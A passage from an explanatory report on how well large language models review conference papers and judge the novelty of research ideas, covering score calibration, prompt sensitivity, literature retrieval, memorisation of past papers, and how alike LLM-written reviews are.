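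A reviewer that finds more faults will reject more papers unless it also gives each fault less weight. This could especially hurt papers with very original ideas and some minor flaws, though this experiment didn't test originality. Models also weigh the same fault differently. Four models found the same discrepancy in a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

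### Ranking papers as well as another human

The result that points the other way concerns ranking. For each ICLR 2027 submission with three human reviews, Guo set one reviewer aside and averaged the other two. He then compared how well the third reviewer's rating and the model's percentile estimate predicted that average:

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | Third reviewer's correlation | Difference (95% interval) |
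|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | +0.21 (−0.01 to +0.42) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.36) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.37) |

All three intervals include zero, so the models may be no better than a third reviewer, but they are unlikely to be much worse. Percentiles allow finer distinctions than a four-point rating, which could have helped the models. When Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels, Opus 5.5's advantage was still 0.22, and the interval just excluded zero (0.02 to 0.42).

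The agreement of 0.44 is better than it looks, because ICLR 2027 reviewers agree so little with each other that even a perfect judge of their shared opinion would reach only about 0.5. But it measures agreement about overall merit across all papers, so a model could score well and still fail to recognize the most original ones.

### How a good ranking produces bad verdicts

A model can rank papers perfectly and still reject the best one. Suppose an expert and a model estimate the percentiles of six papers, and the model gives a 3 to any paper above a fixed cut-off:

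| Paper | Expert's percentile | Model's percentile | Rating with a cut-off of 42 | Rating with a cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 85 | 54 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 99 | 58 | 3 | 2 |

The model ranks the papers in exactly the same order as the expert, but its estimates range only from 35 to 58. It accepts four of the six papers with the lower cut-off and none with the higher one, so the higher cut-off excludes even F, which the expert considers one of the best papers at the conference. A conference that accepted the model's top two papers would get E and F in both cases.

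The numbers are made up, but the cut-offs are realistic. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 60th. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49), while its percentiles did better (0.66).

LLM reviewers can also compress their scores toward the top of the scale. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 gave 50 ICLR 2026 papers an average of 6.8, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was 0.87 points in GPT-5's scores and 1.53 in the human ones, but GPT-5's scores still correlated at about 0.6 with the human average. Two open models also gave high, tightly bunched scores, but these had almost no correlation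 with the human ratings, so compressed scores don't always preserve a good ranking.

Some squeezing of scores toward the average is reasonable, because an uncertain judge should avoid extreme estimates. Suppose a model's raw scores correlate at 0.5 with papers' true merit, both follow a bell curve, and the top 30% of papers deserve acceptance. The best estimate of a paper's merit is then only half as many standard deviations from average as its raw score. If the model accepts only papers whose estimated merit is high enough for the true top 30%, it will accept about 15% of all papers and reject about half of those that are outstanding (two standard deviations above average in true merit). If the conference instead accepts the 30% of papers that the model scores highest, it will accept about 71% of the outstanding ones.

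Using each version's own top 30% also makes verdicts more stable. Guo found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed on about 46 of 56 papers this way, compared with 32 when he used their raw ratings. But the method didn't clearly bring their verdicts closer to the human ones.

### Papers the models remember

Testing LLM reviewers on outstanding papers from past conferences is risky, because those are the papers they are most likely to recognize. Given only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, Opus 5.5 recognized 28, including 10 of the 15 orals. It guessed the first author of 27, all correctly. Zyskind found a similar pattern in Schopf and Färber's benchmark, where current models showed signs of recognizing 72% of the ideas with the top novelty score and 33% of those with the lowest.

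A model's memory of a paper can make the score too high if the paper was successful, or too low if the model mistakes the paper itself for earlier work. That mistake could be why the models in Zyskind's test described 58% of the top-scoring ideas as already studied, compared with 28% of the lowest-scoring ones.

Even a model's report that it recognizes a paper can be misleading. Opus 4.6 reported recognizing 11 of the decided ICLR 2026 papers and accepted all 11, although the conference had rejected three and the authors had withdrawn another. Guo expected about 5 acceptances, based on the model's verdicts on similar papers. Opus 4.6 also reported recognizing 19 of the ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared on arXiv months after the model's release. Its reports of recognition may partly have reflected how favorably it rated the papers.

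Memory is a smaller concern for the comparison of orals and posters, at least for Claude. The Claude model in that study, Opus 4.6, recognized only 1 of the 60 titles in Guo's test.

The ICLR 2027 decisions, due on 16 December 2026, will allow a test on outcomes the models can't have memorized. Guo preregistered the analysis and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol review 1,000 randomly chosen submissions, while the Claude and Gemini models reviewed smaller samples. He will check whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as one human reviewer's score does, and whether they improve on predictions from the average human score. Once the conference names its orals, he could also use the reviews to check whether the models ranked those papers above the posters.

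## How much does the verdict depend on the prompt and on looking up earlier work?

Deleting one sentence from a prompt can change an LLM judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs of ideas it compares. Looking up earlier work has so far improved the verdicts of only some judges, even though novelty depends on what already exists. Systems that search the literature often give the same reasons as human reviewers, but they are less reliable at deciding whether an idea is new.

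### Novelty labels from review text

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, by Noy Sternlicht and colleagues, tests how LLM judges respond to changes in the prompt and the setup. ICLR reviewers no longer score novelty, so the researchers took novelty labels from the written reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the remarks that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of them without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 47.

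A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. Opus 4.6 then removed results and comparisons from the abstracts so that the judges saw only the ideas.

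These labels still mix novelty with quality, because the novel papers also had high ratings and the others had low ones. A judge could therefore do well on this human-only set by recognizing good research.

For a second set, the researchers kept the 154 novel papers and replaced the others with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea, and couldn't search the literature. The researchers assumed each generated idea was less novel than the human ones. This set matters more in practice because developers mostly use novelty judges to score machine-written ideas.

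### One change at a time

The judges were six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 deadline. The reference prompt contained an instruction to act as a senior reviewer, a definition of novelty, and a warning against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. In pairwise judging, each model compared every pair six times, three times in each order. The idea it chose more often won, and a tie counted as wrong.

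Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one part of this setup at a time. The largest differences came from three short prompts without a definition of novelty:

- **Prompt A** says that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel.
- **Prompt B** leaves out the sentence about reviewers and asks which idea is novel.
- **Prompt C** says that reviewers judged one idea *more* novel than the other, and asks which.

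The share of pairs in which each judge preferred the human idea to the generated one was:

| Judge | Reference prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% | 60% |

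Without the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points, and its verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%). GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 6 points.

Testing the judges only on human papers would have made GPT-5.4 look steadier than Opus 4.6. On the human-only pairs, GPT-5.4 lost about 7 points after the same deletion and Opus 4.6 lost about 21. But when the pairs included generated ideas, GPT-5.4 lost about twice as much as Opus 4.6.

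Removing the warnings from the reference prompt made all six judges worse on pairs with generated ideas, by 6 to 21 points, but made little difference for most judges on human-only pairs. A likely reason is that many generated ideas string known methods together, and the warnings are instructions to discount such combinations. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also found that LLMs combine existing approaches far more often than people do.

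The same deletion had mixed effects when judges rated ideas one at a time. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose from 70.5 to 77.5, while Opus 4.5's fell from 78.4 to 70.3. This could be partly because the deletion made the judges more lenient, which would help a strict judge and hurt one that was already lenient. GPT-5.4 was strict with the reference prompt. Its published scores imply that it called none of the generated ideas novel and only 70 of the 154 human ideas that reviewers had praised. Leniency can't explain the changes in pairwise judging, where even a strict judge has to pick one of the ideas.

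Developers also use novelty judges to show that one idea-generating system beats another, and the result can depend on the prompt. When Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those of the stronger Opus 4.5, it chose Opus 4.5's in 38% of pairs with the reference prompt and 67% with Prompt A. The GPT judges' choices varied less in this comparison, by at most 7 percentage points.

### Does it matter if the labels are wrong?

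Different labels could change which prompt looked more accurate, but GPT-5.4 would still have changed its verdict on 86 pairs when the prompt changed. If a judge prefers one idea under one prompt and the other idea under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Chance can't explain most of these changes either, because random changes would go in both directions about equally often, and at least 81 of the 86 moved away from the human idea.

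This argument works only if the prompts contain the same question, and the questions in Prompts A and B differ slightly. Prompt A is about what reviewers thought, while Prompt B is about the judge's own opinion, so a person could answer them differently without contradiction. Prompt A may also contain a hint. Only the human ideas had ever gone to conference reviewers, so a judge could look for the idea that reads like a real submission.

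Two other results limit this objection. When Opus 4.6 rewrote every idea as a short statement of purpose and mechanism, which removes many differences in style, GPT-5.4 still got 90% right with Prompt A and only 22% with Prompt B. GPT-5.4's accuracy also differed by 34 points between Prompts A and C, which both mention reviewers and ask nearly the same thing.

The judges' measured accuracy does depend on the labels. For the generated ideas, the labels rest on an assumption that only one expert, a computer science professor, checked on 30 pairs. The professor spent about five hours comparing the ideas without knowing which were machine-written. Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of the pairs. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

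This is stronger evidence than 30 random pairs would be, because most of these pairs were the ones where the assumption was most likely to fail. But the professor followed the same instructions as the judges, including the warnings against haphazard combinations, so an expert with a more generous definition might have disagreed. Only four of the pairs came from a set with ideas by a newer model, GPT-5.4. When the researchers generated the ideas with newer models, some judges preferred the human idea less than half the time. Either those judges were wrong or some of the newer models' ideas were better than the researchers assumed.

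### How a literature lookup works

A judge that relies on memory may not know the paper that makes an idea old. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, built a system that looks for such papers before it assesses novelty. It takes a finished paper and works in five steps:

1. **Extract.** The system collects the title, abstract, list of references, and the sentences in which the authors cite other work.
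2. **Search.** It looks up the cited papers in Semantic Scholar. GPT-4.1 also writes five keyword queries to find related papers that the authors didn't cite. The system drops anything published after the submission.
3. **Rank.** An embedding model orders the papers by how similar their titles and abstracts are to the submission's. An LLM then reorders them by methods, problems and claims of novelty, and the system keeps the top 20.
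4. **Compare.** GPT-4.1 summarizes the methods, problems and results in each of the 20 papers and maps how they relate to each other. For each contribution the authors claim, it then finds the closest earlier work and checks whether the claimed difference is real.
5. **Decide.** GPT-4.1 condenses the comparison into five sentences that resemble the novelty section of a review.

Afzal and colleagues drew most of their prompts' content from reading human reviews. They noticed, for example, that reviewers don't simply trust a paper's account of earlier work, so they instructed the model to check it independently.

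In a manual check of 50 claims from the system's comparisons, 68% were accurate, 28% had minor mistakes, such as the wrong author or year, and 4% were substantially wrong.

### What 75% and 87% agreement mean

Afzal and colleagues tested the system on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025 whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. A human annotator selected the sentences about novelty in each review. GPT-4.1 rewrote them as one paragraph and picked out two or three core judgments, such as "the method is a small extension of earlier work". It then compared the system's paragraph with the reviewer's in two ways:

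- **Reasoning.** GPT-4.1 checked whether the system had made each of the reviewer's core judgments. The agreement was 86.5%.
- **Conclusion.** GPT-4.1 classified the novelty in both paragraphs as sufficient, insufficient or mixed. The classifications matched 75.3% of the time.

When the researchers compared two human reviewers of the same paper in this way, agreement was only 65.1% on reasoning and 62.8% on conclusions.

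This doesn't show that the system judges novelty better than a reviewer. The researchers classified the tone of 352 reviews, and 234 of them discussed novelty negatively. If those correspond to verdicts of "insufficient", a program that always gave that verdict would match about 66% of conclusions, more than a second human reviewer did. The system would outperform that program by about 9 percentage points.

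The reasoning figure favors assessments that cover many aspects of a paper. Reviewers often comment on only one. They reached different conclusions on 45 papers, and on 34 of those they had discussed different aspects. A system that covers the method, the application and the earlier work every time will repeat more of what any one reviewer said, and the points that reviewer didn't make don't lower its score.

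GPT-4.1 also wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human ones and decided whether they matched. The result was more modest in a separate check, where three PhD students compared the system's assessment and a human reviewer's with a reference review. They preferred the system's in 36% of judgments and called 41% ties. The researchers used the same 182 papers to design the prompts and to test them, so agreement might be lower on new papers.

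Most of the improvement came from the prompt. A simple prompt reached 39.3% agreement on reasoning and 24.7% on conclusions. The researchers' own prompt raised these to 80.0% and 71.5%, and the steps for summarizing and organizing the earlier papers added only a few points. The researchers didn't test a version without the related papers, so the experiment doesn't show how much looking them up helped. They also found that the system's core assessments relied on papers that the paper under review already cited. When the system found a relevant uncited paper, it usually just recommended a comparison.

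### A checker for ideas and a checker for claims

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which assesses short ideas. It searches by keyword and uses the whole idea as a query to find similar passages. An embedding model narrows the results to 100 papers, and an LLM picks the 10 that best match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. GPT-4o then gives a verdict after seeing 15 examples with expert explanations.

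Its standard for novelty is low. An idea passes if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them to a new field.

Two of the researchers labeled the ideas, agreed on 67, and kept 32 of those for testing. The checker got 81% right, compared with 68% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt and 78% for the prompt from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's idea-generating agent. Its lead over the agent's prompt is a single idea, 26 right instead of 25. The same two researchers had also written the explanations in the examples, which could have biased the checker toward their particular view of novelty. Every prompt was given the same 10 papers per idea, so the test compared prompts rather than search methods.

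Shahid and colleagues tested the search separately on 58 ideas that weren't novel, most of them from published papers. The full system recognized 90% of them as not novel. When the LLM ranked papers by general relevance instead of matching each part of the idea, the share fell to 14%, although the two methods' lists of 10 papers had about eight in common on average. Under such a low standard, one missing paper can decide the verdict. But the test measures only whether the system can recognize a known idea, so a checker that called everything unoriginal would have scored 100%.

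Prompt wording mattered here too. Two prompts with similar instructions got 0% and 60% right on a validation set of only 10 ideas.

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. The system extracts up to three claimed contributions from a paper and writes 6–12 search queries. In one example, the queries returned 2,328 results, which the system filtered to 73 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the full texts of the paper and each candidate found for those contributions, and decides whether the candidate can refute a claim of novelty.

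To refute a claim, the model has to quote a passage from both papers. Software checks that the passages appear there, and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if they don't. This protects authors from invented evidence, but the system will also miss some real overlaps. It can't analyze figures or reliably read equations, so it may overlook an earlier paper whose similarity lies in the mathematics. A verdict of "cannot refute" therefore means that the system found no conflicting paper, but the idea may still not be new.

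Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and published the reports. They hadn't yet measured how well its verdicts agree with reviewers' judgments, but they list this as future work.

### Small gains from retrieval

Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five abstracts of related work for each idea. On pairs with generated ideas, this raised accuracy by 16 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5. The other four judges' accuracy changed by 5 points or less, and none improved significantly. The search excluded anything published in the six months before the conference deadline, to avoid finding early versions of the submissions, so it could have missed some of the most relevant competing work.

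GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search arXiv without limit before judging each idea. It reached a macro-F1 of 78, compared with 89 for Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost about ten times as much. Because the two judges used different models, this comparison doesn't show whether searching helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers also tested two dedicated checkers, the Idea Novelty Checker and the novelty check from the AI Scientist, which searches Semantic Scholar repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. They ran both with newer models and compared them with their cheapest setup, the reference prompt with little reasoning and no search:

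| Macro-F1 | Opus 4.6, human-only | Opus 4.6, with generated ideas | GPT-5.4, human-only | GPT-5.4, with generated ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56 | 64 | 52 | 53 |
| AI Scientist's check | 65 | 77 | 48 | 48 |
| Cheapest prompt | 74 | 85 | 73 | 77 |

The dedicated checkers cost up to 32 times as much. Four of the six people who created the Idea Novelty Checker also worked on this study, so there is little reason to suspect they set it up carelessly.

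The Idea Novelty Checker did worse partly because its standard for novelty is low. Its scores imply that it called 83–86% of the ideas in the human-only set novel, including about three-quarters of those whose originality reviewers had disputed. Many of those disputed ideas probably did differ from earlier work in some respect, which is all the checker requires, but to count as novel in the test, an idea had to be novel enough for a top conference.

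The checker's looser standard doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the checker would probably still have done worse than the cheap prompt with a stricter one. If we assume that each judge's underlying scores for novel and less novel ideas follow two bell curves of equal width, we can estimate how well it separates the two groups regardless of its standard. The checker's error rates then correspond to an AUC of about 0.70–0.73, and the cheap prompt's to about 0.82–0.86.

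### Two known parts and a new combination

To find out why retrieval helped so little, the researchers read ten cases in which it had turned a correct verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. One of the ideas combined two ways of measuring how different two probability distributions are. The first, the "tree-sliced Wasserstein" distance, arranges the possible values on random trees and averages the results. The second, a family of measures based on Sobolev spaces, can be fast to compute on trees and similar networks. A reviewer praised the combination as novel.

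Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 noted that both parts of the idea already existed but called the combination "a genuinely new synthesis". The search then found a 2019 paper on tree-sliced distances and a 2022 paper on the Sobolev approach. Given their abstracts, the model called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients" and judged it not novel.

But the model already had the information that both parts existed. A search would find those two papers whether or not anyone had combined the parts, so finding them is almost no evidence about whether the combination is new. If anything, finding both parts but no paper that combines them is weak evidence that the combination is new. The abstracts could have shown that the parts fit together more easily than the model had judged, which would be a fair reason to call the idea obvious. The model would then have needed to explain why the step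 was easy, rather than match each part to a paper.

Retrieval also caused the opposite mistake. Sonnet 4.5 proposed ChemoSense, a system that learns representations of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed it as a broad combination of known components. After reading five related abstracts, it called the idea novel because none of them described the whole of it. Five abstracts are a tiny sample of the literature, so the idea's absence from them is weak evidence that it is new. The prompt probably encouraged both errors by telling the judge to assess novelty against the papers provided.

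The researchers chose examples where retrieval did harm, so the examples don't show how often it helps. On the set with generated ideas, retrieval made 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts wrong. The published scores imply that it also corrected about 25 wrong ones. So retrieval changed at least 47 of the 308 verdicts, even though its average effect was small.

### Do the two results conflict?

Afzal and colleagues report that their system, which looks up earlier work, agrees closely with reviewers, while Sternlicht and colleagues report that lookup rarely helps. The two findings are compatible because Afzal and colleagues did not compare their system with one that had no related papers. Their largest gain came from rewriting the prompt, which fits Sternlicht and colleagues' finding that wording matters a great deal.

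The tasks also differ. Afzal and colleagues' system starts with a finished paper, whose authors have already cited much of the closest earlier work and explained how theirs differs. It then writes a paragraph, which can credit one contribution and criticize another. The judges in the newer study saw only an abstract of each idea and had to decide either whether one idea was novel or which of two was more novel. Schopf and Färber found a similar contrast in their benchmark, where models gave many of the reviewers' reasons but seldom the same score.

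The mix of labels probably matters too. A skeptical prompt will do well on a set in which two-thirds of the reviews are negative about novelty. In the newer study, half of the ideas or slightly more counted as novel, so the same skepticism would lead a judge to get many answers wrong.

Differences between models are a less convincing explanation. A weaker model might gain more from retrieval because it remembers less of the literature, and the two judges that gained most were older Claude models. But GPT-5.1 gained nothing, even though it was no more accurate than Opus 4.5 with the reference prompt. Versions of a model can also differ in strictness, which makes it harder to compare studies that used different versions.

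A direct test would be to run Afzal and colleagues' system with and without the related papers, using the same prompt and a balanced set of new submissions. The results should include verdicts as well as reasons, and people rather than GPT-4.1 should decide whether they match.

### Tests that need no human labels

Because experts disagree about novelty, some researchers have looked for ways to test judges without expert ratings. *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (Lin, Peng and Fang, 2024) uses 15,000 pairs of arXiv papers from the same field, published 2 to 10 years apart. It assumes that the later paper is more novel and counts a judge as correct if it chooses that one. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right 64% of the time in computer science and 54–57% in mathematics, physics, biology and finance.

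The assumption that newer papers are more novel is a poor one. It would make a routine paper from 2023 more novel than the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most LLMs. It also rewards a judge for recognizing which papers are recent.

Lin and colleagues also built a judge called RAG-Novelty, which retrieves similar papers and rates novelty from 0 to 10. They prompted the model to average the retrieved papers' publication dates and treat a later average as a sign of novelty. Accuracy rose to 72% in computer science and 73% in finance, but the test is close to circular because publication dates also determined the correct answers.

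Liu and Zhai avoid comparing different papers. They score the same paper twice, against two different pools of earlier work, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Their three rules, or axioms, are:

- **Redundancy.** The score should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content. If *s*(*P*, *C*) is the novelty of paper *P* against pool *C*, then adding a copy of *P* to the pool should give *s*(*P*, *C* ∪ {*P*}) < *s*(*P*, *C*).
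- **Relevance.** The score should rise when the pool becomes less relevant, for example when papers from a distant field replace those from the paper's own.
- **Time.** The score should fall when the pool contains later papers, since later work is more likely to include the same ideas.

These tests don't require anyone to decide how novel a paper is. The researchers ran them on ten systems, using 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. The table shows how often the scores from four of the systems moved in the right direction. "Nearest paper" measures the distance in meaning to the most similar paper, without asking an LLM for a verdict. NovaScore uses LLMs to split a paper into claims and look for each one in the pool.

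| Change to the pool | Nearest paper | AI Scientist's check | NovaScore | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 70% | 73% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 73% | 49% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims across other papers | 66% | 50% | 43% | 24% |
| Switch to a distant field | 100% | 89% | 46% | 29% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

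A score that always changed, but in a random direction, would pass half the time. RAG-Novelty did worse than that mainly because its whole-number score didn't change for more than half the papers. The distance measure, which takes little compute, beat the LLM systems in every row. However, the AI Scientist's check covered only three of the areas and ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model might do better. No system reliably passed the test with later papers.

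OpenNovelty did well on a version of the redundancy test. On 100 papers from two areas, it identified every exact copy, 96–100% of paraphrases, and 76–78% of cases where the researchers had spread a paper's claims across the pool. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. This is better evidence for its claim-by-claim comparison than Zhang and colleagues provide themselves, but a planted copy is much easier to spot than a related idea described in different terms.

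The axioms are minimum requirements, so a judge can meet them and still be wrong. In the tree-sliced example, GPT-5.4 rated the idea as less novel after seeing papers that covered parts of it, as the redundancy axiom requires, but it lowered its rating too far. Under that axiom, the score should fall, but this doesn't imply that an idea with known parts has no novelty left. Liu and Zhai point out that assembling known claims can be a contribution.

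The measures did much worse on real disputes about novelty than on planted copies. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases from ICLR reviews in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper to argue that a submission wasn't novel. Adding that paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score didn't change. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47. The named paper typically ranked eighth in similarity, and Liu and Zhai estimate that a measure covering the 20 or so closest papers would have included it more than half the time.

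## Do LLM reviewers make judgments more alike?

When different LLMs review the same paper, they give more similar scores than human reviewers do and share more of the same criticisms. Reviews at real conferences have also begun to overlap more, although nobody knows how much of the increase is due to LLMs. Very little of this evidence is specifically about novelty.

Conferences assign several reviewers to a paper partly because one may notice what the others miss, such as an earlier paper with the same idea. This doesn't help when all the reviewers have the same gap in their knowledge.

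Reviews can be similar in their wording, in the problems they raise, or in their scores, but similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in the others. Two reviewers might both write that "the evaluation is limited", one because the paper uses too few datasets and the other because it leaves out a competing method. Or they might raise entirely different objections and both give the paper a 4. Scores can also match because reviewers use only a small part of the scale. Some LLM judges give most ideas a novelty score somewhat above the middle of the scale, and some recent LLM reviewers give nearly every paper one of two ratings, so their scores would often match even if they ranked the papers differently.

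### Similar wording

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, compares the text of 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. A detector had labeled 21% of the reviews as entirely LLM-generated. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar reviews of different papers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.486 among the LLM-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest.

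The difference is small. If we drew one pair of reviews from each group at random, the LLM-generated pair would be the more similar one about 58% of the time. Among reviews of similar length, the gap was half as large, and the figure was about 54%.

The effect was much larger in a simulation where GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 if the two models wrote them and 0.81 if people did. Any two reviews of a paper will be fairly similar because both describe it. When the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, the average similarity fell to 0.66 for human reviews but only to about 0.84 for the models' reviews.

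Both models had the same prompt, which probably explains some of the similarity. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, but no phrase of that length appeared in even 1% of the LLM-generated reviews ICLR received. Real reviewers use various models and prompts, so their reviews have less in common. Baumann and colleagues also found that after an LLM rewrites papers, they become more alike and tend to get higher scores from LLM reviewers.

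### The same criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms instead of whole texts. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the human reviews. 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 passed all three tests on 60% of its criticisms, compared with 48% for the human reviewer whom the scientists considered the best on each paper.

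To measure overlap, GPT-5.4 compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colors, they have criticized the same figure, but their criticisms don't match. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers corrected the results for its errors:

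| Reviewers compared | Pairs of criticisms that matched |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| A human and an LLM | 5.1% |
| Two different LLMs | 20.9% |

By this measure, LLMs repeated each other about six times as often as humans did. But the measure depends on how many criticisms each review contains. Suppose two reviewers share a quarter of their criticisms. If each lists four, they share one, so 1 of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6%. If each lists eight, they share two, so 2 of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3%. The prompt limited the LLMs to five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8.

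Multiplying each percentage by the average number of criticisms gives roughly 0.9 matches per criticism for two LLMs and 0.3 for two humans, about a threefold difference. The difference might shrink further if human reviewers also had to choose their five most important points.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also simulated panels of three reviewers for the 53 papers that had three human reviews:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one reviewer and passed all three tests |
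|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one LLM | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two LLMs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three LLMs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with one LLM barely reduced the panel's diversity, and authors would have had fewer poor criticisms to read. Replacing all three humans with LLMs reduced diversity sharply. The limit of five criticisms accounts for some of that drop, but the share of criticisms that only one reviewer raised also fell, from 45% to 24%.

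The LLMs tended to criticize the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers but find different faults in them. Together, the three LLMs criticized 83% of the parts that a human reviewer had criticized, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. About a quarter of the LLMs' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. Adding one LLM to a panel can therefore contribute new criticisms, but a second LLM will repeat many of them.

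### Critique overlap at real conferences

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for the same kind of repetition in reviews submitted to conferences and journals, including 299,168 from ICLR. Gusev also cites Hou and colleagues (EMNLP 2026), who found that LLM-generated reviews are more similar to each other than human reviews are.

Gusev's method has two steps. First, an LLM called GPT-6 Luna lists the problems that each review raises. Then it sees the lists from all reviews of one paper and groups together any problems that the authors could answer with a single fix or reply. If *A* and *B* are the sets of problems in two reviews, their critique overlap is

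|*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Gusev averaged the overlap across all pairs of reviews of each paper, then across papers.

At ICLR, critique overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers raised slightly more than seven problems each in both years, so shorter reviews can't explain the increase. Two reviewers of the same paper shared 0.61 problems on average in 2026 and 1.10 in 2027. A third review still added 5.46 problems that the other two had missed in 2027, down 11% from 6.12 in 2026. Overlap also rose at ICML, from 8.4% to 11.6% between 2025 and 2026, and slightly at NeurIPS.

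Three other LLMs repeated both steps on a smaller sample, and their results also showed a rise in overlap at ICLR, of 8–10 percentage points. Their estimates of how much overlap there was differed, though, and no person checked how the LLMs grouped the problems, so they could all be making the same mistake.

The similarity between whole reviews of the same paper barely changed, from 0.65 in 2026 to 0.66 in 2027 on a rescaled measure. Looking only at text similarity would have missed the increase in shared criticisms.

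### Is the overlap due to LLMs?

Gusev used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that an LLM had probably written or edited. At ICLR 2027, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 27.5% on average, compared with 14.5% for two unflagged reviews. But some papers have an obvious flaw that every reviewer mentions, and those papers might also have received more LLM-written reviews.

To rule this out, Gusev compared pairs within the same paper. A paper with two flagged and two unflagged reviews provides one pair of each kind, and both pairs are about the same flaws. Flagged pairs overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs in 2026–2027 and 3.0 points more in 2024–2025. Another method, which can use more of the papers, gives a gap of 7.7 points for 2026–2027. NeurIPS and ICML had similar gaps.

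Two reviews in the same LLM style might also be easier to match, even if they make different points. Gusev tested this by having Luna rewrite two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from before ChatGPT, keeping the reviewers' points. Polishing the reviews' language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style can therefore explain only part of the gap.

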